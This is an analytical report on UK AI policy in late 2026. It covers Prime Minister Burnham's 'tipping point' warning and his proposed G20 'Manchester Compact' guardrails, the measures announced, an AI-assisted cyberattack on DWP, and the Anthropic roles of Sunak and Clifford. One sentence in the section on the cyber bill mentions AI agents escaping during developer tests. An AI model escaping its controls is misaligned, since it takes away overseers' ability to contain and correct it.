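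Burnham was firmer when he used his own words. He told the MPs that AI had reached a "tipping point" and could become seriously harmful, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The official version, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, is firmer still. It leaves out the words "highly uncertain", the reasons progress might slow, and the fact that many of the figures came from the companies. It also describes frontier models as advancing "much faster than anyone expected", although some researchers had been predicting this kind of progress for years. Burnham added a political demand that people always keep control of AI systems.

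On the scale of influence, this is a change in the leader's stated view. In September Burnham had balanced the risks against the benefits, and by the end of November he was warning of a dangerous turning point. AISI's work clearly supplied the argument and some of the wording. The letter itself may not have changed his mind, because he had already spoken to AISI and the two company heads by the time it was finished. His staff may have wanted a written version of what he had already heard so that he could publish it. Clinton had been glad in 1998 to have "experts to cite", and Burnham's request that AISI publish the letter served the same purpose.

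A cyberattack in the week before Burnham's appearance had also made the subject urgent. Hackers forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and benefits, to take services offline. Burnham told MPs that the speed and nature of the attack indicated the use of AI tools. Investigators had not yet established who was responsible. He also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no breakdown of those reports, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

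### Decisions and promises

Burnham proposed four "guardrails" for an international agreement:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves the public, in science and medicine for example, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

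He wanted the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to adopt them as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. His other measures had got further by early December 2026, though not by much:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Cabinet committee with Burnham in the chair | Announced |
| International standards from AISI | Due before the G20 meeting in Miami |
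| Manchester Compact | An aim for the summit of 27–28 November 2027 |
| Reviews of the benefits attack and of all departments' cyber defences | Ordered |
| £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protecting public services | In the Budget |
| National Cyber Action Plan | Due on 9 December |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Government promised to pass it |

The Cabinet committee is the most definite change in how Britain handles AI. Because the prime minister chairs it, departments cannot easily ignore decisions they dislike. But Burnham had only just announced the committee, and it had not yet made any decisions.

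Neither the compact nor the money can have started with the letter. *The Times* had reported in October that the government planned to seek a global code for AI at the Manchester summit, and the Budget came before Burnham's evidence. The compact is the hardest item to deliver, because the G20 includes the United States, and Trump had dismissed the need for guardrails in September. Burnham told MPs that the world could not wait until the summit to act.

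Downing Street announced no law for the companies that build frontier models. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covered essential services such as health, energy and water, as well as data centres and companies that manage IT for others. These organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours or risk fines. Those reports would help the government respond when an AI-assisted hacker attacked a water company, but the bill would not require OpenAI or Anthropic to show AISI a model or to report that their agents had escaped during a test. It did not yet apply to government services like the one hackers had just disrupted, though ministers promised an amendment committing them to review that exclusion.

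Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, told ITPro that the government should consider making openness a condition of doing business in Britain, because the laboratories were unlikely to let the world "see under the hood" voluntarily. Burnham asked for openness and offered AISI's help with testing. A foreign developer could respond to a legal condition by withholding its product from British customers, and AISI would then have even less to examine. It is uncertain whether a developer would give up that market to avoid a test. The voluntary system, however, had apparently failed to secure a model from Anthropic in September.

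### Later posts at Anthropic

By then two of the people who had shaped British policy on AI had taken jobs with Anthropic. Sunak became a paid, part-time senior adviser in 2025. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments vetted former ministers' new jobs, though it could not punish anyone who ignored its advice. Its *Business Appointment Application* (2025) reports no sign that Sunak had made any decision in the hope of a job. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about Anthropic, and his only recorded meeting with the company, apart from large events, was the discussion with Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in May 2023.

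The committee was more concerned that a former prime minister might give Anthropic unfair access to the government at a time of intense lobbying over AI regulation. For two years after leaving office, Sunak was not to lobby the government for Anthropic, start contact with it on the company's behalf, or advise on government contracts. His role was limited to strategy, economics and geopolitics. A separate ban on using confidential government information has no end date.

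Sunak replied that the work was internal and would involve no contact with the government, and that he would give his pay to a charity he and his wife had founded. Anthropic agreed in writing to keep his role separate from its lobbying. But the two-year period for most of the restrictions began in July 2024, so they expired in July 2026, the month Burnham took office. As an MP, Sunak still could not lobby for pay. In 2026 he repeated to The New York Times that companies should not mark their own homework. The remark suggested that he favoured outside oversight, though Anthropic also wanted governments to regulate frontier AI.

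Clifford's case is more awkward because he kept his public post as chair of the research agency ARIA when Anthropic gave him a global lobbying role in 2026. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's letter to Narayan of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked what assessment the government had made before letting him stay, and how it would stop valuable information about ARIA's projects from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the attack on Hugging Face.

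Onwurah's questions imply that the government meant to handle the conflict by having Clifford recuse himself from decisions that affected Anthropic. Recusal can work when such decisions are rare, but Onwurah pointed out that much of ARIA's research involves AI, so he would have to either step aside often or define the conflict narrowly. She asked Narayan to reply by 18 September and to say whether any conflict would be serious enough to require a change of role. Hogarth had faced a similar choice in 2023 and sold his stake in Anthropic.
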